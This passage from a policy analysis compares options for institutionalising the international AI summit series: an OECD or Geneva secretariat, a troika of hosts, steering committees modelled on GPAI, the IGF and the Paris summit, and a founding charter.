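The OECD is the obvious choice if cost and speed matter most. It already runs GPAI's secretariat and has staff who know AI policy. GPAI's ministers met alongside the New Delhi summit in February 2026, so many of the same officials already attend both. The OECD could probably keep the summit series' records with a few more staff.

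However, China belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI. The OECD has tried to bring China closer since the 2000s, but the researcher Judith Clifton found that it had made only limited progress. GPAI's history would not reassure Beijing either, because according to Brookings, the United States joined GPAI partly to build a coalition that would isolate China, and supported having the OECD host its secretariat.

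Recruitment would also be a practical difficulty. In 2024 GPAI was still making arrangements so that nationals of all its members could apply for posts in its secretariat. China and the United Arab Emirates, the announced host for 2028, are not members, so their nationals would need a further exception to work in an OECD office that served the summits.

Housing the secretariat at the OECD might save a few hundred thousand euros a year. But if it led China to send junior officials or stay away, the series would lose one of its main advantages over the G7 and GPAI. Governments that want China to take part should therefore house the secretariat elsewhere, even if that takes longer to set up. Governments that would rather coordinate with their allies might accept the loss, but they already have GPAI for that purpose.

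Geneva looks more neutral. It hosts several organisations that both China and the United States have belonged to, including the International Telecommunication Union and the World Intellectual Property Organization. Swiss officials told the Global Network Initiative's workshop that they wanted to involve such organisations in the 2027 summit and were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums. An office there could start with the Swiss team's files and contacts.

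But putting the office in Geneva would not settle who controls it. A branch of the OECD there would still answer to the OECD's members. The support unit of the Biological Weapons Convention is a better model on this point, because it belongs to the UN's disarmament office in Geneva and serves a treaty that both China and the United States have joined. China would probably accept the UN as the employer, but UN rules on staff and budgets would then apply, and governments that value the summits as an alternative to the UN might object. A separate body under Swiss law could avoid both the OECD and the UN, but its founders would first have to agree on a board and find funding.

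Cameron's G20 proposal suggests another option, an office that moves with the presidency. No country would have it permanently, and each host would have the staff nearby. After the 2027 Geneva summit, the office would move to the Emirates. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* reports that the Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit, so the Swiss and Emirati governments could begin the handover early.

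After that, nobody knows where the office would go. Staff who had to move to another country every year or so might resign, and the office would then have the same turnover that weakened GPAI's. Each host would also control the records while the office was on its territory, and China or the United States might trust one host with them but not the next. Rotating the office would therefore avoid giving one country a lasting advantage, but it would not give every participant a reason to trust the office under each host.

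A fixed office in Geneva with rotating leadership would probably work better. Three or four permanent staff could keep the records, while each host appointed a director for its summit and kept its larger team at home. China and the United States would still have to accept the staff's employer. Switzerland could offer the rooms and even pay for the first year without anyone else's consent, but it could not decide alone who would employ the staff after its summit.

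## A troika of past, present and next hosts

In a troika, the previous, current and next hosts coordinate their plans through officials from their own governments. The troika has no staff of its own, so nobody has to decide who would employ them. It costs little, and the three governments can start without anyone else's consent. The G20 has had a formal troika since its 2011 Cannes summit, which gives some idea of what to expect.

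### How the G20 troika works

The G20's presidency passes to another country every year. The president organises the summit and draws up the agenda in consultation with the other members. The G20 says the troika supports the president and is meant to ensure continuity. In 2025 it consisted of Brazil, South Africa and the United States, the past, present and next hosts.

Each country serves in the G20 troika for three years, first as the next president, then as the current one, then as the past one. Many issues carry over from one year to the next, and *The G20*, from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, points out that a president can use the troika to pursue its priorities over all three years. How much the three countries do together depends on how assertive the current president is and how active the other two want to be.

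The G20 troika has little power to decide anything. Five regional groups take turns supplying the president, decisions need a consensus of all members, and each president has the right to set its own agenda.

The most detailed evidence on the G20 troika's performance comes from the *G20@20 Review* (2025) by South Africa's G20 presidency, which surveyed members at the end of the first full cycle of presidencies. Of the 20 members that responded, nine agreed that the rotating presidency and the troika had been effective in following up on past commitments, eight were neutral and three disagreed. Views on the handover from one presidency to the next were also mixed. Several members credited the troika with passing on knowledge, while some thought the G20 underused it.

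International organisations did better in the same survey, with 15 of the 20 members agreeing that they had monitored commitments effectively when the G20 asked them to. This is probably partly because they have permanent staff. The troika has not produced an archive either. About 70% of members said they had no easy access to a collection of past presidencies' documents, and many rely on a database at the University of Toronto.

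Even so, members do not want to formalise the G20 much further. Some proposed that the three troika countries agree on joint objectives, but many warned that this could limit each president's right to set the agenda. The review recommends a stronger troika to coordinate longer-term priorities, but leaves open how far the troika should influence a president's choice of priorities.

### The European Union's trio

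In the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, the presidency changes every six months. Three successive presidencies form a trio and agree on a common programme for their 18 months, and each then prepares a more detailed programme for its own half-year. (Velasco and colleagues attribute the trio to the European Council, but that is a separate body, in which the EU's leaders meet.)

In the EU Council presidency trio, the same three countries work together for 18 months, and then three others take over. The G20's troika replaces one member each year. A trio can therefore carry out the programme it wrote, whereas a troika that plans three years ahead soon includes countries that never agreed to the plan. But no country stays on from one trio to the next, which leaves a gap in continuity at each handover.

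Unlike the AI summits, the EU also settles the order of its presidencies years in advance and has a permanent Council secretariat. The trio adds coordination to an institution that already works, so it offers little evidence about whether three hosts could keep a summit series going by themselves.

### What the Oxford memo borrows

Velasco and colleagues combine the G20 and EU models. They take the handover between hosts from the G20. They also consider letting the three hosts draw up the guest list together, which would give the next organisers six months to a year to prepare. Their plan for what they call "coordinated succession" comes from the EU. Three successive hosts would agree on a roadmap of the main agenda items, priorities and intended results, but each would still choose the specific priorities and deliverables of its own summit.

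The memo does not specify whether the three hosts would stay together as a block or change one at a time, though its definition of a troika implies that they would change one at a time. In that case, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could agree on a roadmap before the Geneva summit, but India would leave the group afterwards, and the new member would inherit a plan it had no part in writing. The hosts would have to renegotiate the roadmap at every handover or accept that the newest member might ignore it.

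The roadmap's time span has also become a problem. Bletchley, Seoul and Paris took place within 15 months, so an 18-month plan would have covered all three. Paris, New Delhi and Geneva span 28 months, so a roadmap for three summits would now have to last more than two years, a long time in AI. Velasco and colleagues recommend regular updates, but the roadmap provides less continuity the more often hosts rewrite it.

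It is also unclear how much the troika would decide. A committee would set the agenda for advanced AI and the host would set the rest, so the troika would mostly coordinate the order and timing of topics. That may be useful, but it is a smaller role than the term "coordinated succession" suggests.

### The troika with the actual hosts

If the AI summits had used a troika since Seoul, its members would have been as follows.

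| Summit | Previous host | Current host | Next host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2024 | United Kingdom | South Korea | France |
| Paris, 2025 | South Korea | France | India |
| New Delhi, 2026 | France | India | Switzerland |
| Geneva, 2027 | India | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates (announced) |
| Sixth summit, 2028 | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates (announced) | Not yet named |

Britain would have left after Seoul and South Korea after Paris. By New Delhi, no member of the troika would have hosted either of the first two summits. France would have left by Geneva, and India would be the longest-serving member, having joined before Paris as the next host. The members' experience in the troika would therefore cover about three summits.

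Some promises take longer to keep than a host would stay in the troika. South Korea would still have been a member at the Paris summit, when the safety frameworks promised at Seoul were due. By the New Delhi summit, several frameworks were still missing, but neither South Korea nor the United Kingdom, which had negotiated the commitments as co-hosts, would have been in the troika to ask about them.

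India, Switzerland and the Emirates were all guests at Bletchley, so their officials have some experience of the series. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister now responsible for the Geneva summit, attended both Bletchley and Paris, according to the Swiss Federal Council. But a guest may not know, as a host would, which governments resisted a text or what they were offered to change their minds.

A written record could outlast the three summits. The memo's timetable includes standard handover procedures within a year, and these could require each host to leave a file for all its successors, not only the next one. A secretariat would still have to keep the files and remind new hosts to read them.

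### Naming the next host in time

A troika is complete only if governments name the next host before preparations for the current summit are well under way. Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to choose hosts two years ahead, and to name the hosts of the next three summits within six months of the memo, or by about August 2025. By then India was preparing its summit and Switzerland had said it intended to host the following one. The announcement about the Emirates came only in February 2026.

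How much notice Switzerland had as host depends on what counts as naming a host. Rösti expressed interest at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Federal Council declared its intention to host on 25 June 2025, just under two years before the Geneva summit is due to open. Switzerland was confirmed as host at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, 16 months before the opening.

A troika that admitted only confirmed hosts would have left the next host's seat empty throughout the preparations for the New Delhi summit, because Switzerland was not confirmed until they were over. If a declared intention to host had been enough, Swiss officials could have taken part for almost eight months.

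Admitting a country early has a drawback, though. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes the Emirates' plans to co-host in 2027 and host in 2028 as announced but not confirmed, and Japan has also expressed interest in a future summit. If India and Switzerland invited the Emirates into a troika now, they would in effect be choosing the 2028 host, and other governments might reasonably ask who had authorised them.

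### What successive hosts already do together

Successive hosts have cooperated since the second summit without calling themselves a troika. Britain and South Korea cooperated most closely, organising the Seoul summit together. Velasco and colleagues treat this as joint hosting, which provides continuity but can end in deadlock if the two hosts disagree. Their arrangement went well beyond a troika, in which the previous host only advises.

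India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one. It is not clear what co-chairing involved in practice or how much of the preparation India shared. The role may have helped India plan its own summit, which continued the French move towards a broad agenda and a large audience. But a troika cannot make a host interested in earlier promises, even if it makes sure the host knows about them. India's declaration left out even the Paris summit, and a better handover would probably not have changed this, since India can hardly have lacked information about Paris.

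Switzerland made cooperation with India part of its preparations well before the New Delhi summit. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, reports that after the summit the Swiss ambassador to India, Maya Tissafi, spoke of a handover from Prime Minister Narendra Modi to President Guy Parmelin. *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026), in the Free Press Journal, reports that Parmelin met Modi in New Delhi in October 2026 and called India a key partner for the Geneva summit.

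What is publicly known about this partnership mostly concerns policy. Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage* (2026) lists trustworthy infrastructure, data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power, all of which two governments could discuss without a summit. There is less public evidence of the work a troika is supposed to do, such as handing over contacts, drafts and a list of unfulfilled promises. Officials may well have done this in private, but other participants cannot tell.

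The United Arab Emirates is due to co-chair the Geneva summit, so each country in a Geneva troika already works with at least one of the others. The three would mainly need to meet as a group and tell the other participants what they had handed over.

Co-chairing may work better than a troika. The G20 review found that members credit the co-chairs of finance working groups with strengthening continuity on multi-year work. A co-chair shares responsibility for the result, so it has a stronger reason to learn the details than a government that only attends coordination meetings.

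### The G20 troika under strain

A dispute between South Africa and the United States, which held consecutive G20 presidencies, severely tested the troika model. Stimson Center's *G20 2026* recounts that the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, although it was due to take over the presidency and so belonged to the troika. President Trump also threatened to bar South Africa from the next summit.

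The American presidency began that December and sharply narrowed the agenda. The G20 had 21 working groups in 2025, but according to SAIIA's *The G20*, the United States concentrated on four, covering trade, growth and deregulation, innovation, and energy abundance. Nearly all members had already told South Africa's review that they wanted fewer groups, and Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* says a leaner G20 is not inherently a bad idea. But by July, sources cited in Patrick's (2026) *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* were describing a hollowed-out agenda and a leaders' summit that served largely as the setting for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping.

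Trump then carried out the threat. The guest list for the Miami summit of 14 and 15 December 2026 left out South Africa and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The ban covers President Cyril Ramaphosa and other South African officials. Naharnet's *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (2026) attributes the ban to a diplomatic quarrel that includes Trump's baseless claim of a genocide against white farmers.

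In 2025 the United States, as the next G20 president, stayed away from the leaders' summit in South Africa. In 2026 the United States holds the presidency and is keeping South Africa out, even though South Africa is a full G20 member and, as the previous president, belongs to the troika. The troika will therefore be incomplete for the second year running at the meeting it is supposed to help prepare.

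The American guest list also disregards what members said they wanted. Nearly all of them had told the South African review that the IMF, the World Bank and the UN should remain part of the G20's work. A year later, the heads of all three were missing from the list (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026, *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*). Other members do have some influence over a host. When Europeans objected to posing with the Russian foreign minister at a meeting in Atlanta in October, the Americans cancelled the group photograph but left the invitations unchanged (Sunny, 2026, *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?*).

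The rift between Washington and Pretoria does not show that troikas are useless. No coordinating group could have repaired it, and some contact continued at lower levels. South Africa formally handed the W20, which advises the G20 on women's issues, to the United States in January 2026. Because the W20 is not a meeting of governments, its handover is weak evidence of how officials behaved.

A troika works only as well as the current host allows. This is especially true of the AI summits, because a host could leave out a former host by not inviting it, whereas the United States had to exclude a G20 member to keep South Africa out. Such an exclusion is unlikely among India, Switzerland and the Emirates, but it might happen if China and the United States hosted consecutively.

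### Different aims, unequal partners and no staff

The three hosts in a troika may want different things from their summits. India emphasised skills and access to AI, while Switzerland wants to attract investment and build trust. Both countries could probably agree on a shared agenda item about computing power, since they already discuss it. Advanced AI safety is less likely to be a shared item, because neither has made it the centre of its summit.

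A troika preserves its members' priorities, whatever those are, which is awkward for Velasco and colleagues, who see coordinated agenda-setting as a way to protect work on frontier AI. In 2024, Britain, South Korea and France might have used a troika to keep safety on the agenda for Paris, but a troika in 2027 could just as easily make New Delhi's broader agenda permanent. Governments that want to return to Bletchley's focus on safety would need to agree on the agenda as well as on a group of hosts.

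Velasco and colleagues also warn that larger or more influential countries could dominate the troika. The memo proposes that each host keep the final say over its own summit, which can protect the host but means the shared roadmap binds nobody. Each host gives up some control of its own summit and gains a voice in the summits before and after. That voice is probably worth more to Switzerland than to the United States, which can influence most summits without a seat in the troika. The countries least able to dominate the troika may therefore be the most willing to join.

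The lack of staff is probably the most serious weakness, and the comparison with the G20 understates it. G20 members keep sherpas and finance officials at work every year, whoever holds the presidency, while an AI summit's host assembles a team for one event. To serve in the Geneva troika, India would have to keep some staff working on the subject for 16 months after its own summit, when its ministers have little to gain from it. One named official with access to the files might be enough, but that official would need time for the work and permission to share their contents.

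Nobody has named a host to follow the Emirates, so the troika for 2028 would have only two members. If the following summit takes place in mid-2029, the memo's two-year rule would require governments to name its host by the time they meet in Geneva.

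## A steering committee

A steering committee could keep governments involved after their time in a troika ends. With one, Britain and South Korea could still ask in Geneva about the safety frameworks that companies promised them in 2024. But people use the term for several different bodies, so a government that agreed to a steering committee would not yet know who would sit on it or how much it could decide.

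### Hosts, core states or a mixed group

A hosts' group consists of past, present and future hosts. A core-state committee consists of governments that lead in AI, whether or not they host a summit. A mixed committee also has seats for companies, experts and civil society groups.

| Body | Who appoints the members | What it would decide | Difference from a troika |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' group | Nobody; a government joins by hosting | Handovers and the order of topics | None with three members; a longer memory if earlier hosts stay |
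| Core-state committee | Each core government sends its own official | The agenda on advanced AI over several years | Members stay on between their turns as host, and some may never host |
| Mixed committee | Governments fill their own seats; the other groups elect theirs, or an organiser picks them | Broad priorities, or only advice | Some members do not answer to any government |

A hosts' group that kept all its former members would have six governments for the Geneva summit, counting the United Arab Emirates as the next host. It would retain more experience of past summits than a troika, and governments would not have to argue about membership criteria. However, neither the United States nor China has hosted a summit, so both would be outside the group.

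A core-state committee would include both, once governments had agreed on which states belong to the core. A mixed committee would also need a way to choose its non-government members. If the host chooses them, it can pick people who like its plans. If companies or civil society groups elect their own representatives, the largest organisations will probably have the most say.

### What the Oxford memo means by the term

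Velasco and colleagues use the term for all three bodies. For hosting, they propose a "steering group" to work with past, present and future hosts, which could mean a group of hosts or a separate group that works alongside them. Their executive summary describes a steering committee of Track 1 members that runs summit governance and can propose countries for Track 2. Their table of agenda-setting options describes the committee as an international group of governments and other stakeholders, but their recommendation on the agenda returns to a committee of Track 1 members.

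Even the term "Track 1 members" is ambiguous. Velasco and colleagues want leading AI companies in the track. In one passage they give the companies observer status, but in another they propose this only if governments reserve membership for countries. Their final table describes countries and companies together as a core group for discussion and decision-making. Companies could therefore be full members of the committee, observers or neither.

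The committee's powers vary too. In the executive summary, it decides the agenda on advanced AI, but in the final table it provides guidance and expertise "while preserving host leadership". The implementation timetable does not mention creating a committee. The paper has thirty authors, so these differences probably come from drafting rather than deliberate choice, but governments would still have to resolve them before they could set up a committee.

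### If the committee and the host disagreed

Suppose a core-state committee wanted the Geneva summit to examine which companies had published their safety frameworks and to issue a declaration about those that had not, but Switzerland, which hopes to attract AI investment, did not want to name companies. A committee would exist to deal with disagreements like this hypothetical one.

The committee would set the agenda for Track 1, so the item would stay on the programme. But Velasco and colleagues would also let hosts shape their own summit's agenda within the agreed roadmap, and Switzerland might take this as permission to give the item only twenty minutes at the end of the day.

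Velasco and colleagues leave hosts with final authority over their summit's deliverables, meaning the declarations and other results, but their memo does not specify whether these include the Track 1 declaration. If they do, Switzerland could allow the discussion and then publish nothing. If they include only the results of the wider programme, the committee would control the Track 1 declaration, which is the most important text.

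The proposal also does not give the committee a chair, a voting rule or a way to resolve disputes. Like any group of governments, the committee's members could publish a joint statement without Switzerland, but it would not be the summit's declaration. They could also return to the subject at an interim meeting.

Switzerland might not have a seat on the committee. Velasco and colleagues name sixteen possible Track 1 members, and Switzerland is not among them. Only Track 1 countries could bid to host under their proposal, so it would have excluded Switzerland, which the series has since chosen as a host. A committee that kept to their list would give the Swiss government instructions it had no part in writing.

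In practice the host would probably win, because it controls the venue, the invitations and the draft. Other governments could press it by not sending their leaders, but they can do that without a committee. A better rule might guarantee a full session and a published summary for each item the committee chose, and let the host decide whether to seek a declaration. Switzerland could then avoid endorsing criticism of a company, but a summary of the discussion would still be published.

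### GPAI's committee lost its vote

GPAI's design included a mixed steering committee from the beginning. The International Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Organizational fact sheet*, a draft from before GPAI took its present name, describes a planned committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society. The committee would meet two or three times a year and oversee the organisation together with the participating countries.

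According to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the committee then had five government and six non-government members. It drew up work plans, established working groups and assessed applications from countries that wanted to join. It worked under the direction of a council of ministers, which made the final decisions.

The 2022 terms of reference gave each side six seats. Three of the government seats went to the outgoing, current and incoming chairs of GPAI, so the committee contained a troika. Member governments appointed three more representatives, one of them from an emerging or developing country. The other side's seats went to the chair of GPAI's expert group and one representative each from science, industry, civil society, trade unions and international organisations. The two sides also shared the chair. In 2023 Inma Martinez, who chaired the expert group, co-chaired the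 committee, according to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023).

If any member objected to a decision, the committee needed a two-thirds majority. With all twelve seats filled, that meant eight votes, so neither governments nor experts could pass a contested decision without at least two votes from the other side. This gave the non-government members influence over the work plan, which the committee drew up from projects the experts had proposed.

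But governments kept the larger decisions. A council of all members approved the work plan, budget and themes. It also took over the power to establish working groups, and the committee could now only make proposals about them. The experts could influence which projects reached the council but not GPAI's overall purpose.

GPAI's 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work also took away the vote. GPAI replaced the committee with a Steering Group that prepares proposals but is expressly "non-decisional". Its first members were to be fifteen countries, the EU, three expert centres and the co-chairs of ten working groups, so experts may well have outnumbered governments. A plenary of all member governments makes the decisions, and companies, trade unions and civil society groups can speak there as observers but not decide.

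In three years, the non-government members went from holding a majority of the seats to holding half of them, and then to sitting in a group that makes no decisions. Whether they lost influence is less clear. The old committee usually met twice a year, while the terms for the new group suggest monthly meetings, and any member can put forward agenda items. Helping to write proposals every month may give members more influence than voting on them twice a year.

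Velasco and colleagues cite GPAI's steering committee as a precedent and warn that such a body can be ineffective if its non-government members are only token participants. Lucia Velasco was a member of that committee, which gives the warning some weight, but the memo does not say that GPAI's experts were token participants.

### The Internet Governance Forum's advisory group

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups discuss internet policy. A 40-person Multistakeholder Advisory Group prepares it. The UN official Li Junhua appointed the current members in April, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review by DENIC, which manages Germany's .de domain. Jennifer Chung, a vice-president of the domain registry DotAsia, chairs the group.

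The group has a say over the programme. When it met in Nairobi in June 2026 to prepare for that December's forum, Kenya, the host, proposed the theme "Governing the Future of Intelligence". Some members objected that "governing" sounded too much like "government" and could upset the balance between governments and everyone else. Others pointed out that "intelligence" also refers to spying. The group put off its decision until July. The host of an AI summit can announce a theme without this kind of approval. The group also agreed on a schedule for collecting and evaluating workshop proposals, with a final programme due in October.

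Governments can probably accept civil society helping to choose the IGF's workshops because the forum does not negotiate anything. In 2026 a UN expert meeting advised against giving governments a separate track there. According to DENIC, the worry was that such a track could eventually turn the forum into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate. The AI summits, by contrast, have each produced a declaration or joint statement. A government that would let civil society help choose workshops may still refuse to give it a say in the subject of a text that the country's president has to endorse.

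During talks in late 2025, some participants proposed a similar advisory group for UNGIS, a network that coordinates UN agencies' work on the information society. The proposal did not win enough support. In May 2026 UNGIS instead set up a group of 15 to 20 members for "consultation and engagement", DENIC reports.

Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommends that AI summits learn from the IGF's advisory group, and suggests steering committees as one way to involve outsiders in both setting the agenda and drafting outcomes. The IGF is a good precedent for setting the agenda but not for drafting outcomes. An advisory group like the IGF's would suit an AI summit's workshops and public programme better than its declaration.

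### The Paris committee

France's committee is the only one of these precedents that was part of the AI summits. Official accounts differ on its size. The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports about 40 countries and international institutions, plus non-government members. The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) reports about 30 and mentions no other members.

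The committee met five times. It gave high-level guidelines to five working groups, each led by a French envoy, which prepared the summit's results. India sat on the committee and in all five groups, so it was more involved than the title of co-chair alone suggests.

The working groups probably offered non-government members more opportunity than the committee did. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, describes the group they chaired for India and France, which met for seven months. It had 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations, so companies and civil society made up about a third of its members. But its task was to look for points of consensus and map the needs of AI governance, so even an influential member could not have committed governments to much.

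Four researchers and advocates wrote in Tech Policy Press that the Paris committee and working groups had "variable impact", and that civil society groups are increasingly invited to speak at summits but are still largely excluded from setting the agenda. Their organisations want a larger role, so they are not neutral. Still, reactions to the Paris statement suggest that many participants did not get what they wanted. According to CSIS, many civil society organisations were extremely disappointed, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

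The committee may have listened to its non-government members despite the disappointment, since some companies and campaigners want opposite things and no statement could have satisfied them all. But a seat on the committee clearly did not give a member a veto. The committee served only one summit, so it is impossible to tell from its record whether a standing committee would make later hosts follow up on earlier promises.

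### Memory, expertise and ownership

The best argument for a core-state committee is probably continuity. The Oxford memo's list of possible members includes all of the first four hosts and the United Arab Emirates, so they could keep following up on promises long after their own summits. If one of the sixteen governments lost interest, the other fifteen might continue.

A committee could also help a host that knows little about advanced AI by bringing in outside experts without giving them seats. Velasco and colleagues want experts to contribute to the committee's roadmap. A permanent seat makes more sense for people who can tell the committee when it is asking the wrong question, because an expert who attends one session may not have the chance to do so.

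The value of shared ownership is harder to judge. A government that helped choose a topic may be more willing to pay for work on it or to report on its own progress. But the host, which does most of the work, would have a smaller stake in its summit. Countries outside the committee would have no stake, and the memo's list includes no African or Latin American country.

### Deadlock and capture

If a committee of sixteen decided by consensus, any one member could block an item. The agenda would then tend to consist of topics no member objected to, and a committee meant to keep difficult subjects on it could end up removing them.

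If the committee voted under GPAI's old two-thirds rule, a proposal would need eleven of the sixteen votes. The EU and five of its member states would hold six of them and could block any proposal by voting together. The United States and China would have one vote each, and either could respond to losing a vote by sending a junior official to the summit.

A lower threshold for adding agenda items might avoid both problems. If any four members could add a subject, no single member could block it. Members who disliked the subject could still refuse to endorse a text. This would work for discussions, but it would lengthen the agenda, so the committee would need to limit the number of items.

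Some of the Seoul commitments are overdue, and the firms that made them would be among the most likely candidates for seats on a mixed committee. They could sincerely argue that the summit had more urgent things to discuss than those commitments. As observers they would have no vote, but they would still have influence because governments depend on them for information about the most capable models.

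GPAI's 2022 rules offer a partial remedy. Experts had to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions in which they had a stake. On an AI summit committee, a company's representative could answer questions about its framework, then leave the room while the others decided whether to put the matter on the agenda. This would help little if the remaining members were competitors, who might be just as late.

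Civil society members are more likely to be powerless on a committee than to capture it. In GPAI they had one seat in twelve. A seat is more useful if its holder can add items to the agenda, see drafts when governments do and publish a dissent. Without these rights, the seat lets the host claim to have consulted civil society but gives civil society little in return.

### The United States and China on one committee

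China is not on the OECD's list of GPAI members, so GPAI is not evidence of whether the two countries could share a committee. The AI summits are more encouraging, since both countries endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and both are on the memo's list for Track 1.

Governments commit to less by signing a declaration than by sitting on a committee, though. DENIC notes that the New Delhi text was very general and that the United States avoided specific commitments there. At the same summit, the White House official Michael Kratsios dismissed the UN's AI dialogue as a bureaucratic monster, which does not suggest much enthusiasm for new standing bodies. China has proposed its own world organisation for AI and may prefer to put its effort into that.

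Washington and Beijing also have a reason to join. If only one took its seat, it could influence the agenda in the other's absence, so neither would want to stay away if it expected the other to join. But if Washington refused, other governments might worry that the committee would look like China's project, and if Beijing refused, it would look much like GPAI.

The United States and China could probably both accept a committee that planned topics two years ahead and left declarations to the host. They are much less likely to accept one that could overrule them when they hosted, or that examined American and Chinese companies by name. A committee that couldn't examine those companies would be less useful for following up on the Seoul commitments, because companies from both countries made them.

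The international network of AI safety institutes would be a natural source of technical advice, but Velasco and colleagues warned that relying on it heavily could discourage Chinese participation. China did not belong to the network when they wrote their memo. A committee that wanted China to take part would need Chinese experts among its advisers from the start.

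## A founding charter and fixed membership

A steering committee of leading AI states needs a list of members, and so does any system in which members vote on the next host. A founding charter would provide that list and set rules for admitting new members, making decisions and choosing hosts.

Nobody seems to have published a draft charter for the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues come closest, suggesting some of the rules it should contain. GPAI also held yearly summits, and its terms of reference, revised in 2022, are a useful guide to what a charter could cover. The G20, by contrast, has settled members but no charter.

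| Question | GPAI's terms of reference, 2022 | G20, by custom | Oxford memo's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Responsible adoption of AI; no work on national defence | Economic cooperation | Governance of advanced AI, with a wider programme beside it |
| Members | Countries and the EU, if they endorse shared values on AI | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | A core group that meets certain criteria |
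| Admission | Two-thirds vote of ministers | Consensus | Criteria under periodic review; no voting rule |
| Removal | Review, then a two-thirds vote of ministers | Consensus | Not covered |
| Decisions | Two-thirds vote if any member objects | Consensus | Not covered, apart from a vote on bids to host |
| Host | The chair, whom members elect by simple majority | Regional groups take turns | Core members bid and vote; regions take turns |
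| Between summits | Officials of all members meet three times a year | The president arranges meetings | Interim meetings of the core group |

Governments would probably argue longest about the rules that the memo leaves open, because those rules determine who can block whom.

GPAI's procedure for removing members was quite careful for a voluntary body. A simple majority could open a review of whether a member still acted on the shared values. The member could respond in writing, and ministers could then remove it by a two-thirds vote. A removed member could apply again. The terms also gave every member a seat on the ministerial council, so a host had no right to exclude one.

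A charter could also specify how senior the participants should be. Some countries send heads of state to the AI summits while others send much lower-ranking officials, which Velasco and colleagues think can create tension. They recommend following the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, where everyone knows that leaders should attend.

The purpose clause may be the hardest to write, since governments disagree about whether the series is mainly about advanced AI. This was easier for GPAI because its members had to share certain values, and its terms refer to their "like-mindedness". A forum that includes both the United States and China cannot rely on shared values. It could borrow its purpose from a text that both have endorsed, but the Bletchley Declaration is about frontier AI and the New Delhi Declaration does not cover it.

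### Treaty, terms of reference or custom

A charter does not have to be a treaty. A treaty can create an organisation that employs staff, owns property and collects fees, but it binds states under international law, and many governments need their parliament's approval to join one. Velasco and colleagues describe the summit series as a forum for dialogue and consensus-building, without the authority to make decisions. A treaty seems excessive for such a forum, and the list of leading AI countries might change before enough parliaments approved it.

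Terms of reference carry much less legal weight. GPAI's state that membership creates no legally binding rights or obligations. Governments approved a revised version at a meeting in Tokyo in November 2022 and replaced much of it less than two years later. They can make such changes quickly because the terms aren't legally binding, but for the same reason a member that breaks the rules can at worst lose its membership.

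American policy also favours a non-binding text. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, yet his government endorsed a declaration that refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks. Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to soft commitments even though it opposes binding rules and new governance bodies. This administration might accept a few pages of procedure that expressly created no obligations, but it would almost certainly reject a treaty.

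The G20 has managed without even terms of reference. According to the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the group originated in a June 1999 statement by G7 leaders in Cologne, which promised an "informal mechanism for dialogue" among important economies. The G7's finance ministers then chose whom to invite to the first meeting, in Berlin that December. Members later developed routines instead of rules. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, a detailed study of the G20, finds that the group's troika and sherpas, among other mechanisms, substitute for a central office.

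Some defend this informality. An article in The Conversation attributes much of the G20's influence to the flexibility it gives members, though the article also credits the members' power. The German finance ministry, quoted in The Citizen's *Will G20 countries help South Africa after US tries to bar it*, describes the group's decisions as voluntary commitments that carry considerable political weight.

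The G20, however, does have a clear membership, and any change to it requires consensus, as when the African Union joined in 2023 (Fortune, 2025). When the United States decided to keep South Africa out of the 2026 summit, President Trump could withhold an invitation but could not expel the country from the group. By October, South Africa's ambassador in Washington said his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the host for 2027, according to Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026). A country left out of one AI summit has no comparable claim to an invitation from the next host.

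A charter might not have got South Africa into the Miami summit. An article in Semafor argued that if one president could exclude a member, middle powers such as Indonesia and South Korea should expect the same, and it urged the other members to be ready to boycott American meetings. European foreign ministers went to the Atlanta meeting anyway. A written rule would have given them something to cite, but they already knew that South Africa was a member and were still unwilling to stay away. A rule would probably do more against a less powerful host or in a dispute about an ambiguous case.

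### Four ways to choose participants

Velasco and colleagues compare four models of participation. In the model closest to present practice, the host chooses who attends. This is quick and lets the host match the guests to its agenda, but others may suspect favouritism.

A curated membership is a set group of countries that qualify under agreed criteria. The members can go into more depth because the same governments return each time, and other countries can see what they would have to do to join. But powerful members may dominate, and fair criteria are hard to define. The memo lists a measure of computing power as one possible criterion, with a question mark after it.

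A blended model keeps a permanent core and lets the host add guests, much as the G20 does. Global Summitry Project's *About the G20* lists Spain, the UN, the IMF and the World Bank among the "permanent" guests. But the United States left the heads of the UN, the IMF and the World Bank off its guest list for the Miami summit, so the host evidently decides whether even these guests are invited.

The fourth model opens the summit to every country. Nobody can then complain of exclusion, but a text that has to suit all countries tends to commit them to little, and the agenda may become too broad.

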